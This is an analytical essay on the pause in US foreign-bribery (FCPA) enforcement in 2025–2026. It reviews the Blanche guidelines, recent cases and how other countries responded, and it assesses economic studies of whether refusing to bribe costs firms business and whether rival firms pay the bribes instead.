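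In the second item on the list, Blanche reasoned that the government should prosecute people who pay foreign bribes because those bribes hurt American business. Lockheed and others had also cited harm to American business, but they blamed the ban and argued that the government should enforce it less.

The case for prosecuting a bribe depends partly on who lost the contract. If a German firm beats an American bidder by paying a bribe, the American firm's loss is a reason to prosecute. The same is true if the briber is American, as when Lockheed took the Japanese fighter contract from Grumman. But if an American firm pays a bribe and beats only foreign bidders, no American competitor has suffered, so prosecutors need some other reason to act. American companies have long said the law is unfair to them in this kind of contest.

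Blanche wrote that the department would not choose its targets by nationality. The test does depend on the loser's nationality, not the briber's, but a foreign company meets it by beating one American bidder, while an American company meets it only if another American company wanted the same contract.

Taken to its limit, this approach would shift the advantage to A. If American prosecutors impose an expected penalty of $5 million on B and none on A, then A bribes and earns $8 million, while B refuses and earns nothing. The official still collects $2 million and the public loses $6 million. The guidelines stop well short of this, because prosecutors still target American firms that pay large bribes or deal with cartels. But the guidelines fit poorly with Article 5 of the OECD Convention, which bars prosecutors from considering national economic interest, though the government can reply that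 prosecutors everywhere set priorities.

Blanche's memorandum also weakens Trump's security argument. Blanche quoted the 2017 National Security Strategy, from Trump's first term, which warned that terrorists and criminals thrive where governments are weak and corruption is rampant. If that is right, an American company that wins a port by bribery also weakens the government whose cooperation it will need to run the port safely.

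### Cases closed and cases brought

The Justice Department dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. It also dismissed one indictment on the eve of trial and ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements early. Under such an agreement, prosecutors charge a company but suspend the case while it pays a penalty and reforms. Miller Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) lists Albemarle, Stericycle, ABB and Honeywell among the companies whose agreements ended early. ABB is Swiss, so the leniency was not limited to American firms.

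There were few new corporate cases. The department listed three for 2025 in its *Fraud Section Year In Review*. For 2026, the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) describes one involving Balt, and McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* describes another involving Scoular.

| Company | Date | What prosecutors alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual, American insurer | August 2025 | $1.47 million to officials at six state-owned Indian banks | No prosecution after it reported itself; gave up $4.7 million |
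| Smartmatic, voting-machine company | October 2025 | Over $1 million to a Philippine official for election contracts | Indictment, which it is contesting |
| TIGO Guatemala, subsidiary of a Luxembourg-based group | November 2025 | Monthly cash payments to members of Guatemala's Congress | Deferred prosecution; $118 million |
| Balt, French maker of medical devices | March 2026 | Bribes to a senior doctor at a French public hospital | No prosecution after it reported itself; gave up $1.2 million |
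| Scoular, American grain trader | July 2026 | Over $400,000 to Mexican officials to overlook problems with shipments | Deferred prosecution; over $10 million |

The number of FCPA enforcement actions in 2025 depends on what one includes. Miller Chevalier counts one corporate resolution because it leaves out cases like Liberty Mutual's, in which prosecutors take back the profits but bring no charge. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) lists seven Justice Department actions. By either count, the year was far below the recent average. The SEC brought no cases in 2025, which Jaeger says had not happened in a calendar year since 1999, and it had brought none in 2026 by the summer. The Justice Department's FCPA unit still had 22 prosecutors at the end of 2025, but that was a third fewer than a year earlier, according to the law firm Cahill.

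In these cases, the guidelines' influence is clearest in the department's attention to cartels. TIGO Guatemala got some of its bribe money from a drug trafficker, and the department cited this when it explained why it had reopened the investigation. It also stressed that some of Scoular's bribes had reached people linked to a cartel, although the company's staff did not know this. TIGO Guatemala's bribes also secured a law with technical requirements that only it could meet at first, which hurt its competitors. But that case looks more like an ordinary prosecution for a large and well-hidden bribe than an effort to protect American bidders.

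Individuals have had less relief than companies. The department charged five people in 2025 and secured six convictions, two of them at trial. Carl Zaglin, the former head of a Georgia company that sold tactical gear, received eight years in prison for bribing Honduran officials. A Texas jury convicted Ramón Rovirosa of bribing officials at Mexico's state oil company. The department had initially said he had ties to cartels, but the claim was dropped before the trial, and the judge barred both sides from hinting at it.

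Convictions continued in 2026. A jury convicted Asante Berko, a former Goldman Sachs banker, in August over bribes for a power plant in Ghana. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports two guilty pleas from October, one by a man whose former employer had settled the same affair in 2012. These cases, like many recent ones, began long before the pause, so they are weak evidence of how many new investigations prosecutors are opening.

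On 10 March 2026, the department made its main policy change since the guidelines, extending its self-reporting rules to all its corporate criminal cases. According to Mondaq's summary, a company that reports its own bribes, cooperates fully and corrects the problem will escape prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances, though it must give up the profits. A company that falls slightly short of these conditions can have its fine cut by 50 to 75 percent. The policy treats American and foreign companies alike, regardless of what their rivals were doing.

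Trump had objected that enforcement was unpredictable. Anderson's *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement* describes what replaced it as "active but less predictable", because the reasons for closing one case and pursuing another are not always clear. In March 2026 Smartmatic asked a court to dismiss its indictment as vindictive and selective. Whatever the merits of that motion, a policy that ties prosecution to national interests gives more defendants reason to suspect that prosecutors singled them out.

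### How other countries responded

Britain, France and Switzerland agreed to form a joint task force of anti-corruption prosecutors. Nephew (2026) writes in *A Year Later* that such a body would normally have included the United States, and that its purpose is now to make up for the American absence. The European Union adopted an anti-corruption directive, and Britain's Serious Fraud Office made its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years. Miller Chevalier notes successful actions against companies in Indonesia and Singapore. In October 2026 Brazil settled with a Swiss maker of banknote-printing equipment for about 69 million reais.

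Some of these cases would have happened anyway, since foreign bribery investigations usually take years. Miller Chevalier finds that most of the activity in 2025 came from countries that already had a record of enforcement, and calls the signals about future cooperation with American prosecutors mixed. In *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, Kozlov (2026) sees a European commitment to the rules even without the United States, but also obstacles to it.

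The Justice Department did not attend the March 2025 meeting of the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) suggested that having to explain the new policy to the group that December might restrain the administration. Such peer pressure can embarrass a government that wants to be seen as a leader against bribery, but it has less effect on one that is withdrawing from such bodies. The United States left GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption monitor, in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). Only Russia and Belarus had left before. GRECO is separate from the OECD, so leaving it does not release the United States from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention.

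### The critics' replies and the evidence for them

Critics reply that the FCPA already bound many of the rivals that American companies complained about. The evidence for this is good, and some of it comes from the Justice Department. In a footnote to the guidelines, Blanche wrote that the most significant enforcement actions, measured by either the scale of the misconduct or the size of the penalties, had been "overwhelmingly brought against foreign companies". Brewster's list of the ten largest penalties up to 2016 also consisted mostly of foreign companies.

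If American prosecutors can also charge a foreign rival, relaxing the rule for everyone can leave the American firm worse off. Suppose B has shares listed in New York, so both bidders face an expected penalty of $5 million. Both then refuse to bribe, and each expects to earn $5 million. If prosecutors pause enforcement and B's own government does not step in, both bribe and each expects to earn $4 million, so a pause that American companies welcomed would reduce A's expected earnings by $1 million.

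Supporters of the order can cite the same footnote to show that foreign companies pay large bribes. The statistics also leave out companies that American law can't reach, such as a Chinese state-owned builder with no American shareholders and no business on American soil. That is also the kind of rival most likely to compete for a port. The critics' reply therefore works against relaxing the rule for everyone, but it doesn't answer the complaint about rivals beyond the reach of American law.

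A second reply is that a ban protects companies from demands for bribes. An official who knows that a company's managers could go to prison for paying has less reason to ask, and the managers can refuse without seeming to insult him. Bob Dorsey of Gulf Oil made this point about South Korea in the 1970s. The protection should be strongest when the official has nobody else to ask, for instance when he is holding up a company's goods at customs. In a competitive tender he can turn to a rival who will pay, so a company that obeys the ban avoids paying but can still lose the contract.

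There is little evidence that the pause has removed this protection. Nephew, who coordinated American anti-corruption policy abroad from 2022 to 2024, thinks the signal to companies is the most serious danger, but he concedes that it is too early to tell what they will do. He adds that companies may be bribing without anyone having proof, since people who pay bribes hide them. That is true, but they would hide them whether or not the pause had changed anything, so the secrecy is not evidence that it has.

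The third reply is that other governments will follow the American example and relax their own enforcement. There is little sign of this so far. The European governments that responded most visibly moved towards more enforcement, and Nephew finds too little information to say that China is using bribery more. Acorn and Allen's results also give some reason to doubt the prediction, because if American prosecutions did little to raise enforcement elsewhere, a pause in them may do little to lower it.

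However, less than two years is a short time to judge by. TIGO Guatemala began paying members of Congress in 2012, its parent company first reported payments in 2015, and the case ended in 2025. If European prosecutors are opening fewer investigations because they expect less help from Washington, the number of completed cases may not fall until the 2030s.

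## Does refusing to bribe cost a firm business?

Trump's order assumed that American companies lose business when they obey the ban on foreign bribery, as Lockheed's chairman had in 1975. Economists have looked for this loss in data on exports, investment and share prices. Most find one, but it is usually smaller than firms imply when they say they had to bribe, and it falls mainly in the most corrupt countries.

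A company that complains of losing business because it won't bribe may mean one of three things. It may have lost a contract because the official gave the work to somebody else when it refused to pay. It may have lost a market because so many officials in a country expect bribes that an honest firm has little reason to go there. Or it may mean that it could not have survived without paying. A firm can still bid for other contracts after losing one, or expand in Brazil after giving up on Nigeria, but it can't do either after going bankrupt.

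Ideally, researchers would compare firms that paid bribes with firms that refused, in bids for the same contracts. But D'Souza (2009), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, points out that data on actual bribes do not exist, so economists compare business before and after a government bans foreign bribery or starts to punish it. This measures the effect of a law, which may be larger or smaller than the cost of refusing. If firms ignore the law and keep paying, their exports hold up even if refusing would have lost them a lot of business. If they take the law seriously, they may also leave places where they never paid bribes, because one dishonest sales agent could get them taken to court.

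### The United States on its own

For two decades the FCPA bound American firms while most of their foreign competitors were free to bribe, so any lost business should be easiest to find in those years. The earliest evidence is a survey of 250 companies, chosen at random from the Fortune 1000, that Congress's auditors conducted for GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981). Primoff (1982), in *Implications for the Practitioner*, reports that 60 percent of the respondents thought American companies could not compete successfully against companies that bribed. He adds that this does not mean they should bribe. The survey is also weak evidence of lost sales, because respondents were giving an opinion about a law whose accounting rules many of them disliked.

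Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, found no difference between American industry's market share in countries where the Act was supposed to be an important obstacle to trade and its share in other countries.

Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, came to the opposite conclusion. He used four measures to track American business in bribery-prone countries after 1977. Zeume (2016), in *Bribes and Firm Value*, lists them as direct investment, aircraft exports, joint ventures and the ratio of capital to labour. All four pointed to a sharp fall in American business. Hines concluded that the Act had weakened American firms' competitive position without making bribery much less important in those countries.

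D'Souza reports that Beck, Maher and Tschoegl found in another study, published in 1991, that American business suffered particularly in countries where the United States had no regional advantage. That makes sense if a bribe is only one of the things that win a sale. An American exporter has shorter shipping routes to Mexico than to Indonesia, for instance, and may keep a Mexican customer even when a competitor pays a bribe.

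Graham and Hines disagree partly because they measured different things. The market share of American industry as a whole includes goods sold to private buyers, where no official awards the contract, so a heavy loss in a few lines of business might not be visible in the total. Hines examined one of those lines, aircraft, separately. Investment may also react more strongly to the FCPA than exports do. Crippa (2023), in *Do corporate regulations deter or stimulate investment?*, suggests that investors may have taken the law seriously even when prosecutors did not, because a foreign investment lasts a long time and nobody knew how strict later governments would be.

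Because prosecutors brought so few cases in those years, Graham's result could mean either that refusing cost little or that few firms refused.

Hines's result has a different weakness. D'Souza notes that studies of the FCPA generally do little to account for the normal pattern of trade between countries, and often ignore worldwide shocks such as the oil crisis of the 1970s. American firms might have changed their plans for oil-producing countries in those years even if no one had stopped paying bribes. The evidence from this period suggests that American firms did lose business because of the FCPA, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

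### Exports after other countries joined

The OECD Convention made a better test possible, because countries brought their laws into force at different times and many exporters never joined. D'Souza studied trade between 143 exporting and 155 importing countries from 1992 to 2006. She tested whether exports changed after the exporting country banned foreign bribery, and whether exports to more corrupt countries did worse. She compared each pair of countries with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as distance or a shared language. She also allowed for anything that affected all of a country's exports, or all of its imports, in a given year.

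On average, the Convention had no detectable effect on its members' exports, but their exports to more corrupt countries fell by 5.6 percent relative to exports to countries one standard deviation less corrupt. One standard deviation in the data is roughly the gap in corruption between Croatia and Italy.

The figure is relative, so it could mean that sales to Croatia fell, that sales to Italy rose, or both. D'Souza suggests that some exporters may have redirected their goods to less corrupt countries. If they did, they lost a market without losing much trade, which makes it harder to argue that the harm was unavoidable. However, a country's total exports can stay the same while some of its exporters grow and others close.

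The loss also varied by product. The relative fall was 13.1 percent for goods that trade on organised exchanges, such as wheat or copper, and 3.3 percent for specialised goods. A corrupt official can buy the same wheat from somebody else, but a country that needs turbines has fewer suppliers to choose from. D'Souza also gives another explanation. Bribes are easier to hide in the price of complicated equipment, so its exporters may have kept paying them. But Hines had found that exports of American aircraft, which are specialised goods, fell when the United States was acting alone.

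Scandinavian exporters showed no significant effect, while those from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union showed a large one. This may be because Scandinavian firms paid few bribes before the ban and so lost little business when it took effect. Any study that compares business before and after a law would miss the losses of a firm that had always refused to bribe, because those losses would have come years earlier.

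D'Souza counts a country as bound once its law takes effect, though many members of the Convention have never convicted anyone. Basarik Kasap, in *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention*, separates ratifying the treaty from enforcing it. In this analysis, active enforcement can reduce a country's exports, particularly if the figures leave out the United States, the most active enforcer, though the effects depend on the context. Basarik Kasap attributes the fall to compliance costs and to exporters' greater caution. If that is right, some of the lost exports are contracts that firms never bid for, rather than contracts they lost to a briber.

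### Where companies invest

Crippa expected the ban to help companies in some countries and hurt them in others. Where bribery is moderately common, a company can tell an official that its own government would prosecute it for paying, and may still get the business without the cost of a bribe. Where bribery pervades the economy, the ban should hurt the company, because the official can easily find another that will pay. In countries with hardly any bribery, the ban should make no difference.

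He tested this on 3,871 firms, mostly large multinationals, and 86 countries where at least one of the firms set up a subsidiary between 2006 and 2011. Firms from countries in the Convention were about as likely as other firms to invest in clean countries such as Denmark. They were up to 27 percent more likely to invest in moderately corrupt countries. In the most corrupt ones, such as Nigeria, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, they were up to 52 percent less likely to invest.

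A firm's baseline chance of investing in any one of the countries where the ban helped most was about 2 percent, so a 27 percent increase adds about half a percentage point. In the most corrupt countries the chance was about 0.1 percent, and the ban roughly halved it. So the largest proportional loss was in markets that few of these firms would have entered anyway.

The countries with the 27 percent increase are Singapore and Taiwan, which few people would consider moderately corrupt. Crippa's measure compares the number of known cases of foreign companies bribing a country's officials with the amount of business foreigners do there. He reports similar results with measures based on people's perceptions of corruption. But companies from rich countries, which make up most of the Convention's membership, may have had other reasons to open subsidiaries in Singapore. He controls for the host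 country's wealth and trade, among other things, but his data cover investment at only one point in time, so they cannot show that a firm changed its behaviour when the ban took effect.

His second test helps with this problem because it follows investment between pairs of countries from 1985 to 2006. He estimated what would have happened without the Convention by using pairs whose investing country had not joined it. The pattern was similar, but the gains were smaller. Investment rose by about 2 percent in one group of moderately corrupt countries and 9 percent in another, and it fell by about 22 percent in the most corrupt group. The evidence for a loss in very corrupt countries therefore looks stronger than the evidence for a gain elsewhere.

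Even a modest gain counts against the usual form of the level-playing-field argument, which assumes that a firm barred from bribing always does worse. It also supports Bob Dorsey's claim that a ban can help a company refuse. In interviews for *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (Perlman and Sykes, 2017), company managers and lawyers similarly said that foreign officials know about the FCPA and do not expect Americans to pay. Crippa did not directly test whether this is why investment rose, and had no data on companies that work through subcontractors or joint ventures, which might let them keep their distance from corrupt officials.

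American investment in a country also grows more slowly after the first FCPA enforcement action over bribes paid there, according to *Kicking Back against Kickbacks*, and the slowdown is greater where corruption is worse. One case hardly changes how many officials want bribes, but it makes companies reconsider their own risk of prosecution. Those that then hold back investment may doubt that they could operate in the country without paying bribes. This fits the complaint about lost markets, but it doesn't show whether an honest company would have failed there.

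### What investors expected

Share prices reflect what investors think a law will cost firms over many years. On 25 March 2009, the British government put forward the draft of what became the Bribery Act, and newspapers had not reported it in advance. Zeume examined the share prices of 1,097 British firms around that date. Firms one standard deviation more exposed to corrupt countries than average had returns 0.7 percent lower, a loss of about $12.9 million each. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in exposure between a firm with seven subsidiaries in Britain and one with six there and one in Russia.

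After the Act, British firms' revenues in countries outside the OECD grew 12 percentage points more slowly than foreign firms' did. British firms also opened fewer subsidiaries there and made fewer acquisitions than they otherwise would have. Foreign competitors beyond the Act's reach gained about 0.5 percent in value when the draft appeared, so investors apparently expected them to win some of the British firms' business.

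Part of the loss might come from the cost of complying rather than from being unable to bribe. Zeume replies that foreign firms with British operations also lost value if they were exposed to corrupt countries, even though, on his reading, the Act did not require them to set up new internal controls. Revenue also grew more slowly at subsidiaries that stayed open throughout, which lawyers' fees would not explain because they do not reduce revenue. But March 2009 was close to the low point of the financial crisis, and the sales figures cover the recession that followed. British firms may have had less money to expand abroad than their competitors.

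Britain already had a law against foreign bribery, but by June 2008 it had not taken any cases to court. Investors seem to have reacted to the prospect of real penalties, which fits Basarik Kasap's distinction between ratifying the treaty and enforcing it. In *The Impact of Anti-Corruption Laws*, Sanseverino finds that American companies covered by the British Act reduced their business in corrupt countries compared with American companies that were not covered. All of them were already subject to the FCPA, so the added threat of British prosecution was enough to change their plans.

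Trump's pause in FCPA enforcement in February 2025 let researchers test the opposite case. *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* followed 261 companies that American authorities had investigated or punished under the FCPA. On the day of the order, these companies' returns were about 0.69 percentage points higher than market trends predicted, for a combined gain of about $39 billion. *Investors saw less risk in 'corrupt' companies* (Rubenfeld, 2025) puts the average gain at $160 million per company.

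At least part of the $39 billion may reflect the expected savings from dropped cases rather than the value of contracts these companies had lost because of the FCPA. Rubenfeld reports that the companies with ongoing investigations gained the most, and such a company saves money when prosecutors drop its case, even if it wins no new contracts. The former targets also did better than similar companies that had never been in trouble. If investors had expected the pause to help American business in general, as Trump said it would, the similar companies should have gained too. The result also depends on a single day's trading, and Trump announced new tariffs on steel and aluminium that day.

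### What a bribe is worth to the firm that pays it

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, come closest to putting a price on a lost contract. They collected all 143 foreign bribery cases that US authorities brought against listed companies between 1978 and May 2013, and used case documents and company reports to work out what each bribe cost and what the company got for it. The chance of being caught is harder to estimate because bribers who weren't caught don't appear in these cases. They looked for other companies that resembled the known bribers and estimated that a bribing company had a 6.4 percent chance of facing a case.

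The table gives their averages as a proportion of the company's market value (the total value of its shares). The last column gives the equivalent dollar amounts for a company worth $1 billion.

| | Share of market value | Company worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 3.25% | $33 million |
| Bribe | 0.58% | $6 million |
| Expected cost of being caught | 0.33% | $3 million |
| Left for the company | 2.35% | $24 million |

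So bribery was profitable on average, even after allowing for penalties. The companies that the authorities caught lost 5.1 percent of their value, more than the project had brought in. But thirteen of them also faced financial fraud charges and did far worse than the rest. Without those thirteen, the average company caught still came out 0.4 percent ahead after penalties, with almost no damage to its reputation. Karpoff and colleagues calculate that penalties would have had to be 8.3 times as high to make bribery unprofitable.

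Getting caught cost the companies in the study about 1.6 times the value of the project, or about $16 million on the contract in the two-bidder example. With a 6.4 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is only about $1 million, well short of the $3 million needed to deter a firm whose rival is honest. Many firms covered by the law probably kept paying bribes, so the studies of exports and investment may understate what refusing would cost them.

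But a bribe can be profitable without being necessary. The $33 million in the table is the full value of the project, and a company that refused to pay would sometimes have won it anyway. Karpoff and colleagues include this possibility in their model but do not estimate how likely it was. If the company had a one-in-three chance of winning honestly, an honest bid was worth $11 million on average, so the bribe gained it $13 million rather than $24 million. If it had a three-in-four chance, an honest bid was worth almost $25 million, and refusing would have been slightly more profitable.

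These figures also come from bribes that prosecutors discovered, most of which worked. Companies that pay an official and still lose the contract are probably underrepresented, which makes bribery look more reliable than it is.

Officials received about 18 percent of a project's value on average, close to the 20 percent in the two-bidder example. An auction between firms willing to bribe should have pushed the share much higher. The low share is therefore a reason to doubt that a rival was always ready to pay, though it does not prove that the other bidders were honest, because it is hard to run an auction in secret.

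### Whether the firm could have survived

None of these studies tests whether refusing to bribe would have ruined a company, but this is unlikely for large companies because a single project is usually a small share of their value. The average project in Karpoff and colleagues' data was worth about 3 percent of the company's market value, and more than half of the companies were in the largest tenth of listed firms. Losing a project of that size could be a disaster for the division that bid for it, as Siekaczek feared at Siemens, but the company would survive, as Siemens did even after its penalties.

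Karpoff and colleagues find that companies were more likely to bribe when they performed poorly or carried more debt. This fits with what managers say about paying bribes under pressure. But a company can be under a lot of pressure and still be far from bankruptcy.

The claim is more believable for small firms, which these studies mostly leave out. Zeume uses listed companies, as do Karpoff and colleagues, and Crippa's data exclude very small firms, so the ruined partnership in Green's example would not appear in any of them. Zeume mentions surveys in Uganda which found that firms paying bribes tended to grow more slowly. Paying may have slowed their growth, or they may have been too weak to refuse. Either way, the surveys give little support to the idea that a struggling firm can save itself by bribing.

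Nobody knows how often "we had to" is true, because no study follows firms that refused to bribe and counts the contracts they lost. It is probably true of many individual contracts in very corrupt countries, where the drop in exports and investment is clearest. There is better evidence on whether companies had to bribe to stay in such a country, but it supports only the weaker claim that they had to bribe to keep doing as much business there, since companies under the bribery ban did less but did not disappear altogether. In moderately corrupt countries, Crippa's results suggest that the ban may even help them. There is almost no evidence that large multinationals had to bribe to survive, though Green and Kavka would both require a loss nearly that severe to justify the bribe.

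## Does a rival pay the bribe instead?

Premise 3 of the level-playing-field argument is that when a firm refuses to bribe an official, a rival pays instead, so the refusal prevents no corruption. The studies of exports and investment show that firms under a bribery ban do less business in very corrupt countries, but not who gets that business or whether the new supplier pays a bribe for it.

A rival could end up paying the bribe in two ways. It may have been bribing all along, so the refusal only improves its chances. In the example of the two bidders, B bribes whatever A does, and the official collects $2 million either way. Or a rival that had not been bribing may start because the refusal has made it worthwhile. This second case is called leakage, which means that compliance by those bound by a rule increases the forbidden conduct among those outside it. The term is familiar from climate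 policy, where limits on emissions in one country can push polluting production into another.

Refusing to bribe can also lead a rival to stop. If the rival bribes only because it expects the other firm to, it has no reason to continue once that firm stops. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether premise 3 is true.

### Why a rival might start

When firms must pay a bribe in advance, it is worth paying if the chance of winning multiplied by the prize is greater than the bribe. If a rival withdraws, that chance rises and the prize stays the same.

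Suppose a contract is worth $10 million to the winner, and an official will pick the winner at random from the firms that have bribed him. Firms A, B and C have dealt with him before and pay $2 million each. D is a newcomer and would have to pay $4 million. If D joined the other three, it would have a one in four chance of winning, worth $2.5 million on average. That is less than the bribe, so D stays out. Then the governments of A and B begin to enforce a ban on foreign bribery, and both firms withdraw. With only C as a rival, D would have a one in two chance, worth $5 million on average. That is more than the bribe, so D pays it.

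Three firms bribed the official before the ban and two bribe him after it. A and B stopped bribing and D started, which is leakage, but the ban still reduced the number of bribes. The official collects $6 million in both cases, because D pays twice as much as each of the other firms.

But if only A withdraws, nobody takes its place, and the official loses $2 million. D would have to compete with B and C, and a one-in-three chance is worth about $3.3 million, which is still less than $4 million. So a law that makes many firms withdraw at once can cause leakage even if one firm's refusal would not.

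*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) formally models how firms decide whether to enter a foreign market. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a firm in the model can enter honestly or pay an upfront bribe that guarantees access, and profits shrink as more firms enter. A treaty raises the expected cost of bribing for the firms it covers, so fewer of them enter. That leaves more profit for firms outside the treaty and makes their bribes a better investment. This shift of bribery to firms outside the treaty, called leakage, happens only if the treaty deters firms it covers.

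In the model, firms covered by the treaty can also get round it by hiring a company that isn't covered and letting that company pay the bribe. The OECD Convention prohibits this too, but such bribes are harder to trace.

### Foreign firms in Vietnam

Chapman and colleagues were trying to explain a puzzle that two of them, Jensen and Malesky, had found in Vietnam. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky 2017) studied whether the Convention made foreign firms bribe less. Asking the firms directly would not have worked, because a manager who fears prosecution at home has reason to hide bribes as well as not to pay them. After the OECD's stricter reviews began in 2010, the share of firms from member countries that skipped a direct question about bribery rose from about 26 percent to 33 percent.

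They used a list question instead. A random half of the firms saw a list of three harmless ways to speed up a company's registration in Vietnam, such as following the instructions on a website or hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same list with a fourth item, "Paid informal charge to expedite procedures". Each firm reported only how many of the things it had done, so its answer didn't reveal whether it had paid a bribe.

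The averages still show how common bribery was. Firms with the short list reported 1.629 activities and firms with the long list reported 1.882. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.253 must come from the extra item, which means about 25 percent of the firms had paid bribes.

Jensen and Malesky used surveys from 2010 to 2016 to compare firms in Vietnam that registered before 2010 with firms that registered later. Vietnam suits the comparison because some of its investors from the region come from countries in the Convention, such as Japan and South Korea, while others come from Taiwan, China and Singapore, which are not members. Among firms from member countries, the share that paid bribes fell by nearly twenty percentage points. The fall came from firms based in the few countries that actively prosecute foreign bribery, and bribery by other members' firms stayed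 about the same.

Bribery rose among firms from countries outside the Convention, which Jensen and Malesky had not expected. According to the Duke Center for International Development, the rise was large enough to offset the fall.

Rivals may have started paying bribes that other firms had stopped paying, but Jensen and Malesky suggested two other explanations for the rise. Bribery may have been increasing in Vietnam generally, in which case firms outside the Convention would have bribed more even without it. Or officials may have demanded more from these firms to make up for lost income. The Convention would then have caused the rise, but through officials' demands rather than firms' attempts to gain an advantage.

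Registration is also an odd place to look for rivals paying the bribe instead, because a company that pays to get its licence sooner does not usually take one from another company, though it may in industries where the government restricts entry. The survey also asked about government contracts, and about 19 percent of firms had paid a commission when bidding for them. But that question covered only the previous year, so Jensen and Malesky could not compare firms' conduct before and after 2010.

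The list question also misses bribes paid through intermediaries. Hiring a local law firm or consultant was one of the harmless items on both lists, but such a firm may pay the official and hide the bribe in its bill. Chapman and colleagues returned to the Vietnamese surveys and found evidence that firms from member countries bribed through intermediaries. Part of the fall in bribery that Jensen and Malesky measured may therefore reflect bribes that the same firms kept paying through intermediaries.

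### Bribery cases around the world

Firms from inside and outside the Convention compete strongly in Vietnam, so leakage should be easier to find there than in most countries. In *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) looked for leakage worldwide, collecting 1,445 cases from 2000 to 2019 in which a company from one country had allegedly bribed an official of another.

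They then set aside the 787 cases that first came to light in the company's own country. Otherwise, a government that began to prosecute its own firms would make those firms look more corrupt. Of the remaining 658 cases, 307 came to light in the official's country and 231 in the United States, where neither the company nor the official was from. About half of the 658 had ended in a conviction or settlement.

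Crippa and colleagues count a country as reviewed from the year it entered Phase 3, the round of OECD peer reviews that concentrated on enforcement. They compare reviewed countries with countries outside the Convention and members still waiting for their review. Most members had entered Phase 3 by 2014. Member countries brought 259 foreign bribery cases from 2005 to 2009 and 641 from 2010 to 2014.

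Before their reviews, the reviewed countries averaged 0.74 cases a year each. Six years after review, the gap between them and the comparison group had shifted by about one case a year, which Crippa and colleagues report as a fall of 135 percent.

The figure measures a change in the difference between two groups, so the fall can exceed 100 percent even though no firm can pay fewer than zero bribes. Suppose firms from reviewed countries go from ten bribes to two while their competitors go from four to nine. The reviewed firms used to pay six more bribes than their competitors and now pay seven fewer. That is a change of thirteen, or 130 percent of the reviewed firms' original ten. Eight of the thirteen come from the reviewed firms paying fewer bribes, and five come from their competitors paying more.

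The swing alone can't show that the reviews caused the five extra bribes. If bribery was rising everywhere for some other reason, competitors would have paid those bribes anyway, and the reviews would have prevented a similar increase in the reviewed countries.

To separate the two explanations, Crippa and colleagues measured how much firms from each country compete with unreviewed firms in each foreign market. They calculated how similar each pair of countries' exports are, then weighted the similarity by the competitor's share of the market's imports. For example, if Chinese and German exports are equally similar to Italy's, an Italian exporter in the Philippines faces more competition from China, because China sells more there.

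In markets where unreviewed firms hardly compete with reviewed ones, they have no reason to react when the reviewed firms stop bribing. Crippa and colleagues therefore attribute any change in the gap there to compliance by the reviewed firms. They assume compliance is equally strong in all markets, so they count any further change elsewhere as leakage. The table shows the results as percentages of the average number of cases for a pair of countries not yet under the stricter review.

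| Competition from unreviewed firms | Change in the gap | Bribery by reviewed firms | Bribery by unreviewed firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −100% | −100% | 0 |
| Middle third | −143% | −100% | +43% |
| Highest third | −286% | −100% | +186% |

In the most competitive markets, unreviewed firms added nearly twice as many cases as reviewed firms shed. Taken at face value, this means stricter enforcement increased total bribery there.

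### How reliable the estimates are

These percentages are large because they are relative to a tiny average of 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of countries, or about one case a year for every 1,400 pairs. Most pairs have never had a case, since most countries have few companies large enough to bribe officials abroad.

Crippa and colleagues' figures suggest that the fall in the markets with little competition was less than a fifth of the earlier average, although they describe it as roughly equal to all the cases that the reviewed countries' firms had before. Those countries averaged 0.74 cases a year each, and their firms could have paid bribes in any of 194 other countries, which works out at nearly 0.004 cases a year for each pair of home and foreign countries. The fall was 0.0007. The reviews seem to have reduced bribery by these firms without coming close to ending it.

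This doesn't affect the comparison between bribes given up and bribes added, but that comparison assumes equal compliance. In the most competitive markets, reviewed firms may have paid more bribes to begin with and so had more to give up. If they cut twice as many there as in the least competitive markets, leakage would be 86 percent instead of 186 percent, and total bribery would have fallen.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the 186 percent figure. In the example of the four firms, even if many newcomers are willing to bribe on D's terms, no more will join once two firms are paying, because a one-in-three chance of winning isn't worth $4 million. Leakage then replaces only one of the two lost bribes. Newcomers who could pay a little less might replace both. But a firm that would not bribe against three paying rivals before the ban would not do so afterwards either, so this kind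 of leakage cannot exceed the lost bribes. An increase nearly twice as large as the reduction needs another cause, such as officials demanding more from the firms still willing to pay.

Some of the checks in the paper's appendix also weaken the case for leakage. When Crippa and colleagues split the markets in half by level of competition and followed them year by year, they found no clear effect in the less competitive half, although their calculation of leakage starts from a fall in such markets. When they excluded cases that first emerged in the United States as a third country, the link between competition and the size of the effect shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. But the results became stronger when they excluded cases that first emerged in the official's country.

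Other checks were consistent with the reviews having changed firms' behaviour. The gap between the two groups was stable before Phase 3. Phase 2 had no visible effect, and Phase 3 had none on accusations that the authorities later dropped.

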